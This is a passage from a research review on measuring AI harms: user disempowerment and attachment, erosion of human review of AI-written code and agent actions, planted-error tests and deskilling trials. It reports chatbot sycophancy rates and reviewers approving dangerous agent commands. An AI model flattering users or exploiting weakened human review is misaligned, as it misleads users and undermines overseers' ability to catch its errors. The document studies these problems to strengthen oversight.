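The team rated each conversation separately, which is a serious limitation for studying harms that accumulate. Someone who asks Claude every evening whether they handled the day correctly might never have a conversation that rates above mild. After two years, they might have stopped trusting their own judgement, and the team would have recorded hundreds of mild cases. Mild cases get the least attention, but they are far more common than severe ones and could account for much of the cumulative harm. A rate per conversation also doesn't show how many people are affected, since many of the cases could come from a few heavy users.

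The screening also removed most technical work. A programmer who accepts Claude's code for months without reading it could lose the ability to review it, but the screening would probably have discarded those conversations. The study's low rates for software development are therefore no evidence that human oversight of code remains effective.

Even a complete chat history would leave out most of a person's life. A user who asks whether to leave their partner may also have asked three friends and a counsellor, and might have left anyway. Without knowing what the user would have done without the chatbot, researchers can't say how much it contributed to the decision. The team recommends interviews, studies that follow users across many conversations, and randomised trials.

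Anthropic also had a stake in the results, since it supplied the data, the classifiers and half the authors for a study of its own product. It did publish unflattering results, and the team released its prompts so that other companies could run the same analysis. But outsiders can't repeat the study without access to the logs. The results cover only Claude, and other chatbots attract different users and behave differently.

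Other research designs can fill some of these gaps. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) labels individual messages from both the user and the chatbot, for example when the chatbot dismisses contrary evidence or the user expresses isolation. These labels could help researchers see whether the user or the chatbot tends to escalate first, which they can't tell from a single score for the whole conversation. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) connects how people talk to an AI with how well they later do a task without it. If such links hold up, developers could learn which behaviours in their logs are warning signs.

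### Other published figures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It also estimates that 0.07% of weekly users, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% would be around 1.2 million people.

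Comparing these figures with Anthropic's 1 in 1,200 conversations with severe attachment doesn't show which chatbot is safer, because OpenAI counts users and messages, Anthropic counts conversations, and the two companies define attachment differently. A person who uses ChatGPT many times a week also has more chances to be flagged, rightly or wrongly.

OpenAI explains that because these events are rare, catching a useful share of real cases means tolerating some false alarms, and it compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. But it gives no sensitivity or specificity for its classifiers, so readers can't correct the rates themselves. It also warns that its definitions and methods will change, and that future figures may not be comparable with these. Such changes are understandable in a new measurement, but they would make a slow trend impossible to follow unless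 OpenAI also kept running the old version. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had passed 900 million weekly users by February, but does not update the rates.

Scores for a model's replies do not measure rates of use. OpenAI's safety report on its GPT-Live voice models gives a score of 0.82 for emotional reliance, down from 0.88 for the earlier voice system. OpenAI calculated these scores on real prompts chosen because the older models had handled them badly. The drop shows that GPT-Live replies slightly worse in hard cases, not that more users have become reliant.

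Nobody appears to have replicated *Who's in Charge?*, but two later studies of Claude overlap with it. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used a sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026, reduced to about 639,000 by filtering for unique users. Roughly 6% of these sought personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. It was twice as likely to be sycophantic when users pushed back (18% against 9%). These rates measure sycophancy rather than disempowerment, so they neither confirm nor contradict the earlier 8%. They do support the finding that conversations about relationships are especially prone to problems, although both studies came from the same company and used the same general method.

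The closest thing to an outside study has more encouraging results. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) at Stanford University wrote the questions for *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, and Anthropic used them to run Clio on 249,834 conversations from April and May 2026. The human led and the AI assisted in 72% of the conversations. People used Claude's output without changes in 21% of conversations with trivial stakes but only 13% of those with high stakes, which suggests that they take more care when mistakes would do more harm.

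This is compatible with the earlier results, because a small minority of users can be harmed even if most stay in control. It is also weak evidence that users catch errors, since someone can rework a contract thoroughly and still leave Claude's mistake in it. The team tested the classifiers on only ten conversations per question, and the AI's labels initially matched their own 56% of the time. They rewrote the instructions until agreement reached 100%, but on the same ten conversations, so the final figure is little evidence of accuracy on new ones. Shao and colleagues received only grouped results from Anthropic and could not examine individual conversations to check this.

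## Measuring whether human review of AI work still catches errors

Chat records rarely show whether people catch an AI's mistakes. Many organisations also have approval logs, because they require an employee to approve what an AI system produces before it takes effect. These logs show what each reviewer decided and when, but not how many errors the reviewers missed, since nobody recorded where the errors were. An organisation can address this gap by planting some errors itself and counting how many its reviewers catch.

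### Automation bias and habituation

Automation bias can affect someone on their first day with a system. They trust it because such systems are usually right, so they don't check. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* describes flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots followed faulty prompts or failed to act on problems the automation had missed. Error rates were around 55%, even though the pilots could have checked the information they needed.

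Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps repeating. A reviewer may read the first ten permission requests carefully but approve the 200th without taking it in, especially if the previous 199 were harmless.

A single test can show that reviewers miss half the errors, but not whether they used to catch more. To show that oversight has eroded, an auditor needs at least two tests, the first of them early on. Reviewers may also lose the expertise they need to recognise errors, but that takes longer and requires studies of their own skills.

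### What review logs record

Most of what a review log contains has both a worrying and an innocent explanation.

| Change in the log | Worrying explanation | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers approve more | They have stopped looking for faults | The AI makes fewer mistakes |
| Reviewers edit and reject less | Objecting has become more trouble than it's worth | There is less to fix |
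| Reviewers decide faster | They skim | They have learned where the mistakes usually are |
| Reviewers decide more slowly | Work is piling up unread | They read more carefully |
| Reviewers write fewer comments | They no longer engage with the work | They have less to complain about |

In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) nevertheless propose using these logs to classify AI agents in banks. If a bank says that a person approves every important action, they would look for reviewers who take time over approvals and sometimes edit or reject what the agent proposes. If the log shows reflexive acceptance, they would classify the agent as more autonomous than the bank claims. They are right to check the bank's claim, but an attentive reviewer of a very accurate agent would also reject almost nothing. Hsu and colleagues also suggest planting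 errors, which would help to distinguish attentive reviewers from reflexive ones.

Logs are better at ruling out careful review than at confirming it. Someone who approves 120 changes an hour has 30 seconds for each, which is too little time to review a complicated one carefully. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer and tracking approvals per hour, how long items have been waiting and how often reviewers override the AI. If the load goes over the limit, the organisation should slow the agents down or add reviewers.

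Below that limit, even a sensible reviewer checks less as an AI improves. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models someone who weighs the time they spend checking against the cost of the errors they miss. In his main example, a defect takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to deal with if it gets through. The best checking time is then:

minutes of checking = 5 × ln(error rate / 0.85%)

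Checking isn't worth the time if the AI makes errors in fewer than 0.85% of drafts. If it makes an error in 10% of drafts, the reviewer should spend about 12 minutes checking each one. If the rate falls to 1%, they should spend about 50 seconds. About 0.85% of drafts go out with an error in both cases, so the reviewer has cut their checking time by more than 90% without letting more errors through.

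A second reviewer might believe their AI makes errors in 1% of drafts when the figure is still 10%. This reviewer would also spend 50 seconds on each draft, and 8.5% of the drafts would go out with a defect. The two reviewers' times would look identical in a log, though the second would let through ten times as many errors. The figures depend on Lijo's assumptions about how quickly people find defects, and he tested the model on AI reviewers rather than people. But the general point holds under much weaker assumptions, since anyone who thinks errors are rare has less reason to look for them.

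### The study of 400 code reviewers

Yu and colleagues faced this ambiguity when they studied the rise in approvals described at the start. They used public records from about seven months of 2025 on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The records included people's reviews of changes that AI agents had proposed to reasonably popular projects. The team selected the 400 people with at least ten reviews each, who had written 11,429 reviews in total.

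When each person's reviews were put in order and divided into tenths, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last. (The smaller rise given earlier, from 30.1% to 36.8%, compares the first and second halves.) Formal requests for changes fell from 11.2% of reviews to 5.6%. About half of reviewers (52%) became more approving, while 28% became less approving and the rest stayed the same.

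Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments per review on specific lines of code, down from 1.01 to 0.79. Those whose approval rates rose most tended to have the largest drops in comments (a correlation of −0.556). The median time between an agent submitting a change and a person reviewing it rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but this includes time in the queue, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent reading.

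For comparison, the team collected 11,415 reviews of human-written changes to the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved AI-written code 30.7% of the time and human-written code 37.8% of the time. By June, the rate for human-written code had fallen to 29.1%, about ten percentage points below the rate for AI-written code, so reviewers had not become more lenient about everything. The rate for human-written code fell further in July, to 22.2%, though from only 207 reviews.

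Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload is the most likely explanation. They argue that if reviewers had simply learned to trust the agents for good reason, they would have approved more but kept inspecting as thoroughly. But under Lijo's model, a reviewer with well-founded trust should inspect less. Better code would also attract fewer comments from a reviewer who read every line.

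The comparison with human-written code has the same weakness. If the agents improved during 2025 and human programmers didn't, approval rates would have diverged in this way. All four agents the team compared received updates that year. Anthropic's staff say in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* that Claude's code went from "somewhat worse" than human code in late 2025 to rough parity by mid-2026. They are judging their own company's product, and their claim covers a later period, but it makes rapid improvement a plausible explanation.

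The best evidence against that explanation comes from a calculation that separated the effect of a reviewer's experience from the effect of the date. Approval rose with the number of reviews a person had already done, and the date made almost no difference. If better agents fully explained the rise, approval should have risen with the date, whoever was reviewing. However, each person's later reviews also have later dates, and half of the 400 reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, which is not much data for separating the two effects. People may also get better at giving an agent instructions as they work with it, in which case the code they review would improve with their experience.

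The approval rate could also rise because changes need fewer rounds of correction, even if reviewers are as strict as ever about what they finally accept. Most of these reviews only commented, without approving the change or formally requesting revisions. If a reviewer comments three times on a change and then approves it, the approval rate for that change is 25%, compared with 50% if the agent gets it right after one comment.

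Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality over time, so their study is good evidence that reviewers changed their behaviour but weak evidence that they now miss more bugs. Experts could test this by counting the bugs in a random sample of approved changes from early and late in the period, without knowing which were which.

### Users who approve more and interrupt more

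Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a more reassuring interpretation of a similar trend. The company studied people using its coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code asked permission before each action by default, but users could turn this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it in more than 40%.

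But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often while it was working, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that people change how they supervise as they gain experience, from approving each step to letting Claude work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

That is a reasonable way to supervise an agent, and probably the only practical one for long tasks. However, the rise in interruptions is weak evidence that people are watching closely. Someone who approves every step can stop a bad action by refusing permission. Once they turn on automatic approval, interrupting is the main way to stop one, so interruptions could rise even if they object less overall. The Decoder, a technology news site, was more sceptical, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene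 much more often". Both descriptions are fair, since the rate nearly doubled but more than 90% of turns still ran without interruption.

People also interrupt for reasons other than catching mistakes. When Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of them. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to carry on alone. The number of corrections would be a better indicator than the number of interruptions, though it would still leave out errors that nobody noticed.

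Approval rates also depend heavily on what people are approving. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests to carry out a single action but reject 39% of Claude's plans. An overall approval rate could therefore rise just because the product started requesting approval for more single actions.

### Separating ability from reluctance

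A reviewer who lets an error through may have failed to see it, or may have had doubts and decided not to object. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose analysing oversight with signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology for separating these possibilities. It requires two figures: the share of bad items that a reviewer flags, called the hit rate, and the share of good items they flag by mistake, called the false-alarm rate. From these, researchers calculate:

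sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(10%) is −1.28. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell bad items from good ones, and it is 0 for someone who guesses. The criterion is how much evidence the reviewer needs before objecting. It is positive for a reviewer who is reluctant to flag anything and negative for one who flags readily.

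Suppose a reviewer's hit rate falls from 90% to 70%. The table shows two ways this could happen and the approval rate an auditor would see in each if 5% of items were bad.

| | Bad items flagged | Good items flagged | Sensitivity | Criterion | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 | 86% |
| Later, if more reluctant | 70% | 3% | 2.41 | 0.68 | 94% |
| Later, if less able | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 | 68% |

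The reluctant reviewer can still tell good work from bad almost as well as before. If their sensitivity hadn't changed, the new criterion alone would have lowered their hit rate to about 73%, so reluctance accounts for most of the fall. More training would do little for this person. A manager should look at whether the consequences of objecting, such as delaying a release, now discourage them too much. The less able reviewer needs training or better tools. An auditor who watched only approval rates would worry about the reluctant reviewer and might mistake the less able one for an unusually strict reviewer.

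Some reluctance to flag items is justified when errors are rare. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for the best criterion, which rises as errors become rarer. Suppose a criterion of 0 was best for the reviewer in the table when 10% of items were bad. If the AI improves until only 2% are bad, and the harm from a miss and from a false alarm stays the same, the best criterion becomes 0.66, almost the same as the reluctant reviewer's, and the hit rate is 73%. In every 1,000 items, the reviewer used to miss 10 of the 100 bad ones and now misses about 5 of 20, so about half as many errors get through even though the reviewer catches a smaller share of them.

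AI advice can shift people's criterion, meaning how much evidence they need before they say yes, without changing how accurate they are. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, and others had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The groups were about equally accurate, but people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say the theme was present. Their criteria were 0.19 to 0.34 lower than those of people working alone. In two of the three groups that saw recommendations, the criterion also fell significantly between the training and testing rounds.

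Each participant made only 20 judgements, and they were solving word puzzles rather than checking an AI's work. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices, but their participants were members of the public whose knowledge of such puzzles varied. It is not known whether the same is true of pathologists or programmers.

### Planting errors

Signal detection theory works only if somebody knows which items are bad. Airports solve this with threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener flags the bag, the system records a hit. This gives screeners frequent feedback, which they would otherwise lack because real threats are so rare. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports a hit rate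 of 88% at one European airport. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test before they go back to work if their hit rate falls below a minimum.

A company could test the people who review its AI's work in much the same way:

1. It collects errors that would matter if they got through, including mistakes the AI has made before, and puts each into an otherwise normal piece of work. Reid and colleagues also suggest replaying near misses. To establish the right answer for a past case, they would have someone judge it with plenty of time, then compare that with what reviewers catch under their usual workload.
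2. It sets up a block so that a planted error can never take effect, even if the reviewer approves it.
3. It tells reviewers that tests will happen, but not when, and mixes the planted errors into their ordinary work at random.
4. It records whether the reviewer flags each error, and how often they flag work that experts have confirmed is sound. Without the second figure, a reviewer who objected to everything would get a perfect score.
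5. It tells reviewers the result afterwards and removes any planted errors that remain.
6. It repeats the test later with errors of the same difficulty, ideally drawn at random from the same collection.

The last step addresses the main weakness of approval rates. The planted errors are equally hard to catch in both periods, so a change in the catch rate can't come from an improvement in the AI's code. It could still reflect a justified shift in the criterion, as in the example where errors became rarer, so the company should also estimate how many real errors there are.

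A company needs about 200 planted errors in each period to detect a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 80%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real fall. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% takes nearly 700. A team that reviews 1,000 items a month and plants errors in 2% of them would need ten months to reach 200. The test can track a large team or a whole company, but it would rarely show whether one person had become less careful.

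An individual reviewer's sensitivity also can't be scored directly if they catch all 20 of their planted errors, because the formula gives infinity for a hit rate of 100%. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of planted errors, which gives a hit rate of 20.5 out of 21, or 97.6%.

Planting more errors would speed up the measurement, but it would also change the behaviour the company wants to measure. Airport screeners miss more threats when threats are rare, because they become less inclined to report one. Airports add fictional threats partly to counteract this. Similarly, a code reviewer who knows that one change in ten contains a planted error will read more carefully than one who expects to find nothing. A company should therefore plant few errors if it wants an accurate measurement, but can plant more if it mainly wants to keep reviewers alert.

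### A test on users of a coding agent

Anthropic reported a large test of this kind in August 2026. A research firm had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task with Claude Code. Partway through each session, the firm changed the text of one permission request to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving the request had no effect. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Testers refused about 17% of the time when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5% of the time after they had seen 50 or more requests.

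This result makes the 97% approval rate in ordinary use much more worrying. The rate alone could mean that nearly all the commands were safe, but the test suggests that many people would have approved a dangerous one as well.

Anthropic doesn't give a false-alarm rate for the testers. If they rejected safe commands as often as ordinary users reject permission requests, 3% of the time, their sensitivity would be about 0.8, far below that of even the less able reviewer in the table, so reluctance can't be the whole explanation. Sensitivity doesn't distinguish between people who read a command without seeing the danger and people who don't read it at all, though after 50 requests, not reading seems more likely.

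The figures probably exaggerate how careless people are with their own work. The testers were using a practice environment and had nothing to lose. They knew they were being assessed, but not on what, and may have assumed that finishing the task was what counted. The testers who had reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest, unless the firm timed the dangerous request at random. Anthropic published the results to support replacing these requests with an automated check, so it had a reason to want human review to look bad. Still, a fall from 17% to 5% within one session is the most direct evidence so far of the habituation that Yu and colleagues suspected.

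### What planted errors miss

A reviewer may recognise a planted error because it looks artificial. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 professional screeners rate 600 of the fictional threat images from their airport. After correcting for how they had chosen the images, they found that 34% contained a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the software had placed the threat among loose items in a tray, and 8% when it had placed the threat in a bag. If screeners learn to spot bad image editing, their hit rate is a weaker measure of whether they would find a real bomb. Reviewers could similarly recognise a planted coding error if it is a mistake that the AI never makes.

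A more basic objection is that companies can only plant errors they have thought of. The worst failures may be ones nobody expected, like an assumption that seems sensible in each file but is wrong for the system as a whole. Adding real errors that were discovered later helps, but the collection will always be somewhat out of date.

Companies can cover some of this gap by auditing approved work. Lijo recommends that auditors examine finished work without knowing whether it involved AI, and count as an error anything the work's owner would send back. Audits can find errors that nobody anticipated, and they measure how many got through review rather than how many a reviewer might have caught. But auditing takes a lot of work when errors are rare. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.85% of an AI's drafts contain a defect, auditors would have to check 352 drafts and find no defects. Auditors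 can also miss errors, particularly if they rely on the same AI.

Neither method reproduces people's reasons for keeping quiet. A reviewer who flags a planted error is praised. If they flag a real one the day before a product launch, they may have to justify the delay to an annoyed manager, and they may keep quiet next time. Reid and colleagues say that reviewers need the authority to stop an agent, withdraw its access and undo its actions.

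A company can partly test whether reviewers' warnings lead to action by planting an error, leaving it in place after a reviewer flags it, and recording whether the manager acts on the warning. The company would still learn little about what happens when stopping the AI would cost it a great deal of money, because that depends on who holds power in the organisation.

### How much AI-written work people read

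AI developers are an obvious place to use these methods because AI writes most of the code at some of them. According to The Decoder, Claude writes more than 80% of Anthropic's production code, and the company's engineers delivered eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that the share is about 90% for the team that makes Claude Code, and that nobody on that team has a complete picture of how the code works. Google said in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of its new code and that engineers approve it (Blake, 2026, *AI Coding Writes 75% of Google Code but Fails Security*).

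None of these figures measures how much of the code a person reads. An engineer can approve a change after studying every line, after reading an AI-written summary, or after seeing that the automated tests passed. Anthropic's figures suggest that engineers now read code closely less often, or at least much faster. If an engineer needed one hour a day to read all the code in 2024, reading eight times as much at the same speed would take the whole working day.

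*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering managers in the United States and Europe. Of these, 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that the same agents wrote. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 14% said their organisations had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-written code. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, and the answers are people's impressions rather than measurements.

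No developer appears to publish what share of its AI-written code or research a person has read. Companies could estimate this from their own records, since review software can log which files a reviewer opened and for how long. The share would show how far a company's safety depends on AI systems checking each other, and how much code its staff would be seeing for the first time if those checks failed. A low share wouldn't prove that the code is unsafe, because an AI reviewer may well catch more bugs than a tired engineer.

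## Trials that follow people's skills and judgement over time

If an AI reviewer fails, people have to take over, which they can do only if they still know how to do the work. Seeded-error tests don't show whether they do, because reviewers take them with all their usual tools, which may include an AI. Researchers have to take the AI away to find out what people can do alone, and follow them for weeks or months to find out whether using the AI has changed them.

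### Two designs

In a withdrawal test, researchers take the AI away and compare people's scores with those of people who never had it, or with their own scores from before they started using it. The test can fit into an hour. It measures the gap on one day, but not whether the gap grows with use or closes afterwards.

In a repeated-use trial, researchers randomly assign people to different amounts or kinds of AI use for weeks and measure them several times. Random assignment should make the groups otherwise alike, so any difference that develops between them is probably an effect of the AI. But a trial that measures people only while they have the AI can miss a loss of skill, so the most informative trials also include withdrawal tests, which measure people after the AI is taken away.

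Suppose an AI gets 95% of cases right and a worker accepts everything it proposes. The worker scores 95% whether they could get 85% right alone or only 55%, and the difference appears only when the AI is unavailable or wrong. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a milder version of this with logic puzzles. People solved puzzles alone, then with the option of asking an AI, then alone again. Their scores with the AI overestimated how well they did afterwards. Those who had asked for help later solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't, although people who ask for help may be slower to begin with.

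The same unaided score can also mean different things for different people. In this invented example, doctors take a diagnostic test without AI at the start and end of a year. Half of them use AI at work during that year.

| | Start | After a year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors, no AI | 85% | 86% | +1 |
| Experienced doctors, with AI | 85% | 78% | −7 |
| Trainees, no AI | 55% | 75% | +20 |
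| Trainees, with AI | 55% | 60% | +5 |

The experienced doctors who used AI have lost skill. The trainees who used it have improved, but they are 15 points behind the trainees who learned without it. A before-and-after comparison would show only their improvement, so a comparison group is needed to detect the skill they never acquired. A few weeks of practice may restore a lost skill, but someone who never had it needs teaching.

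### Colonoscopy with and without software

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Software can mark possible polyps on the doctor's screen as the camera moves. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without the software in the three months before four Polish centres introduced it with those done without it in the three months after, when doctors were using it for other examinations.

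The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the 19 doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before the AI software arrived and in 22.4% of 648 unassisted colonoscopies afterwards. That is a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The Hospitalist quotes the researchers as saying that every doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they had certainly acquired the skill.

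The software may not have caused the fall. The study did not randomise centres or doctors, and it had no comparison group of similar centres without the software. Science Media Centre Spain (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived. The fall may therefore reflect a heavier workload.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 doctors work without AI software, then with it, then without it again, for a total of 5,013 colonoscopies. The team measured how often each doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before the software, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was removed. For doctors who had done between 100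 and 1,000 colonoscopies, the rate went from 31.9% to 39.5% and then to 36.3%. After the team adjusted for which doctors did the later examinations, hardly any difference remained between this group's first and last rates.

Both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using the software for other patients when they did their unassisted examinations, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may disappear once doctors stop using the software. If so, it could reflect a habit of looking less carefully more than a loss of ability. They cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled less when the software was on.

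The Norwegian result is also less reassuring than it looks. Experienced doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it, in which case their skills had little reason to decline. The margin of error for this group includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. For the less experienced doctors, an average of 17 months passed between the first and last phases, and there was no comparison group to show how much they would have improved in that time without the software. However, Pedersen and colleagues cite evidence that trainees' detection rates level off after about 300 colonoscopies, which would make a flat result unsurprising.

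### A year with cancer specialists

Numbers like these don't show how a skill fades. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) followed the first year of an AI system that drafts radiation treatment plans at a North American hospital group. The researchers worked with 42 people: 15 radiation oncologists, 12 physicists, 7 dosimetrists (who design the plans) and 8 administrators. They held 24 interviews and five workshops, and observed 52 sessions in which staff thought aloud while using the system.

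With the AI, planning became 15% faster and the plans got slightly better. But one dosimetrist who used to draft three or four plans by hand now often stopped at one or two. One oncologist described their intuition as "rusting", and by the ninth month at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning without the AI.

This is weak evidence of how much skill people lost. The researchers had no test from before the system arrived, and the only test of working without it was an informal workshop exercise in which a couple of staff made a plan from scratch and took longer than they used to. The team also changed the system during the year, adding a display of who had decided what and why, partly to discourage over-reliance.

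The study is more useful as a guide to what to measure. The number of alternatives someone drafts before settling on a plan is easy to count, and it fell while every official measure was improving. Some staff had also invented their own exercises. One person made at least one plan a week without the AI, and a physicist ran a weekly bet for coffee on who could best predict the AI's plan before seeing it. Recording the results would make either exercise a regular test of unaided skill.

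### Skills that people never acquire

The evidence is stronger for people who are still learning, because researchers can assign them at random and test them soon afterwards. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues gave high school students GPT-4 to help them practise mathematics. According to *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), the students later did worse without GPT-4, though a version designed to guide them rather than simply help reduced the harm. The students were practising to learn, so the harm was mostly a failure to acquire a skill.

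*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a longer study from China, a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues that used 30 months of records on 26,811 secondary students. After students adopted AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell, and they later did worse on entrance exams. The students chose whether to use AI, so those who adopted it may have been losing interest in school anyway. The comparison between homework and exam scores is still useful because schools already run exams, which serve as withdrawal tests by measuring what students can do without AI.

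In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 working programmers who had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. Half had a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower, a gap reported as 17%, and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, a skill reviewers need when an AI's code is wrong. The group without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which probably explains why the gap was largest there.

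Results seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four people who handed over all the coding finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39% on the quiz. Two who let the AI write the code and then asked it questions about the code took 24 minutes and scored 86%. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers may have learned more anyway. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it couldn't show whether the AI group might have caught up after a week of using Trio at work. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) similarly reports that coding agents raised productivity but harmed understanding.

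Liu and colleagues' experiments show how easily a withdrawal test can exaggerate the harm from using AI. In the first, 354 people solved fraction problems, and about half could ask GPT-5, which already had the answers. After 12 problems, the AI group lost access without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The AI group solved 57% of these and the control group 74%. But the team had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12, and people with the AI could meet that requirement by copying. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the control group had lost most of its weakest members.

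The team fixed this in a second experiment with 667 people by testing everyone before anyone had the AI. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (71% against 77%). People in the AI group also skipped more problems, 10% against 7%, but that difference could be due to chance.

People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, and those who said they had asked for hints solved 76%. Asking for hints may not explain the difference, because the people who did so could have been more able or more motivated from the start. That must have been true of the 37 people who had the AI and didn't use it, since they solved 89%, far more than the control group, although both groups had practised without help.

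The AI group probably did worse because it missed practice that helped the control group, or because people tried less hard after losing a convenient tool, especially as their pay didn't depend on their answers. Fifteen minutes with a chatbot can't make an adult forget fractions. A short withdrawal test can't easily separate ability from effort, so it helps to record skipped problems as well as wrong answers.

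Some experiments find no harm to people's skills. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* cites one by Karny and colleagues (2024) in which people did better with AI, and the researchers detected neither a loss of skill nor any learning afterwards.

### Judging the news

None of these studies measures epistemic dependence, because they test skills rather than beliefs. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring it. For a month, 67 people judged whether news headlines, shown with images, were real or fake. In each session they judged some items alone, discussed them with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and then judged new items alone.

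People's accuracy in detecting misinformation rose by 21% on average when they used the chatbot. When they judged new items after the conversation, their accuracy was 15.3% lower in week four than at the start. The researchers conclude that AI may damage people's ability to detect misinformation in the long run.

The data do not support a conclusion this strong. The study had no group without AI, so boredom or harder items could explain the decline. More importantly, people's accuracy at the start of each session, before they talked to the chatbot, did not change significantly. If they had lost the ability to judge news, that score should have fallen too. Perhaps they made less effort straight after a conversation in which the chatbot had done the work.

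The chatbot was also always right about whether an item was real, because the team had first removed the six items it misjudged. Relying on it was therefore sensible, and the study could not test whether people would notice a mistake. Some evidence suggests they would notice an obvious one. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people were much less likely to adopt an AI's moral advice when it gave bad reasons.

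### Loneliness and attachment

Trials of chatbots as companions are much larger, but their outcomes are less closely related to epistemic dependence. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

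People who talked to the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it, which mainly meant feeling distress without it. But they chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to longer use. The randomised part of the trial found small differences. On a five-point scale, emotional dependence was 0.07 to 0.11 points lower with voice than with text. This estimate isn't a purely randomised comparison, because the team adjusted for time spent, and people spent more time with the voice versions.

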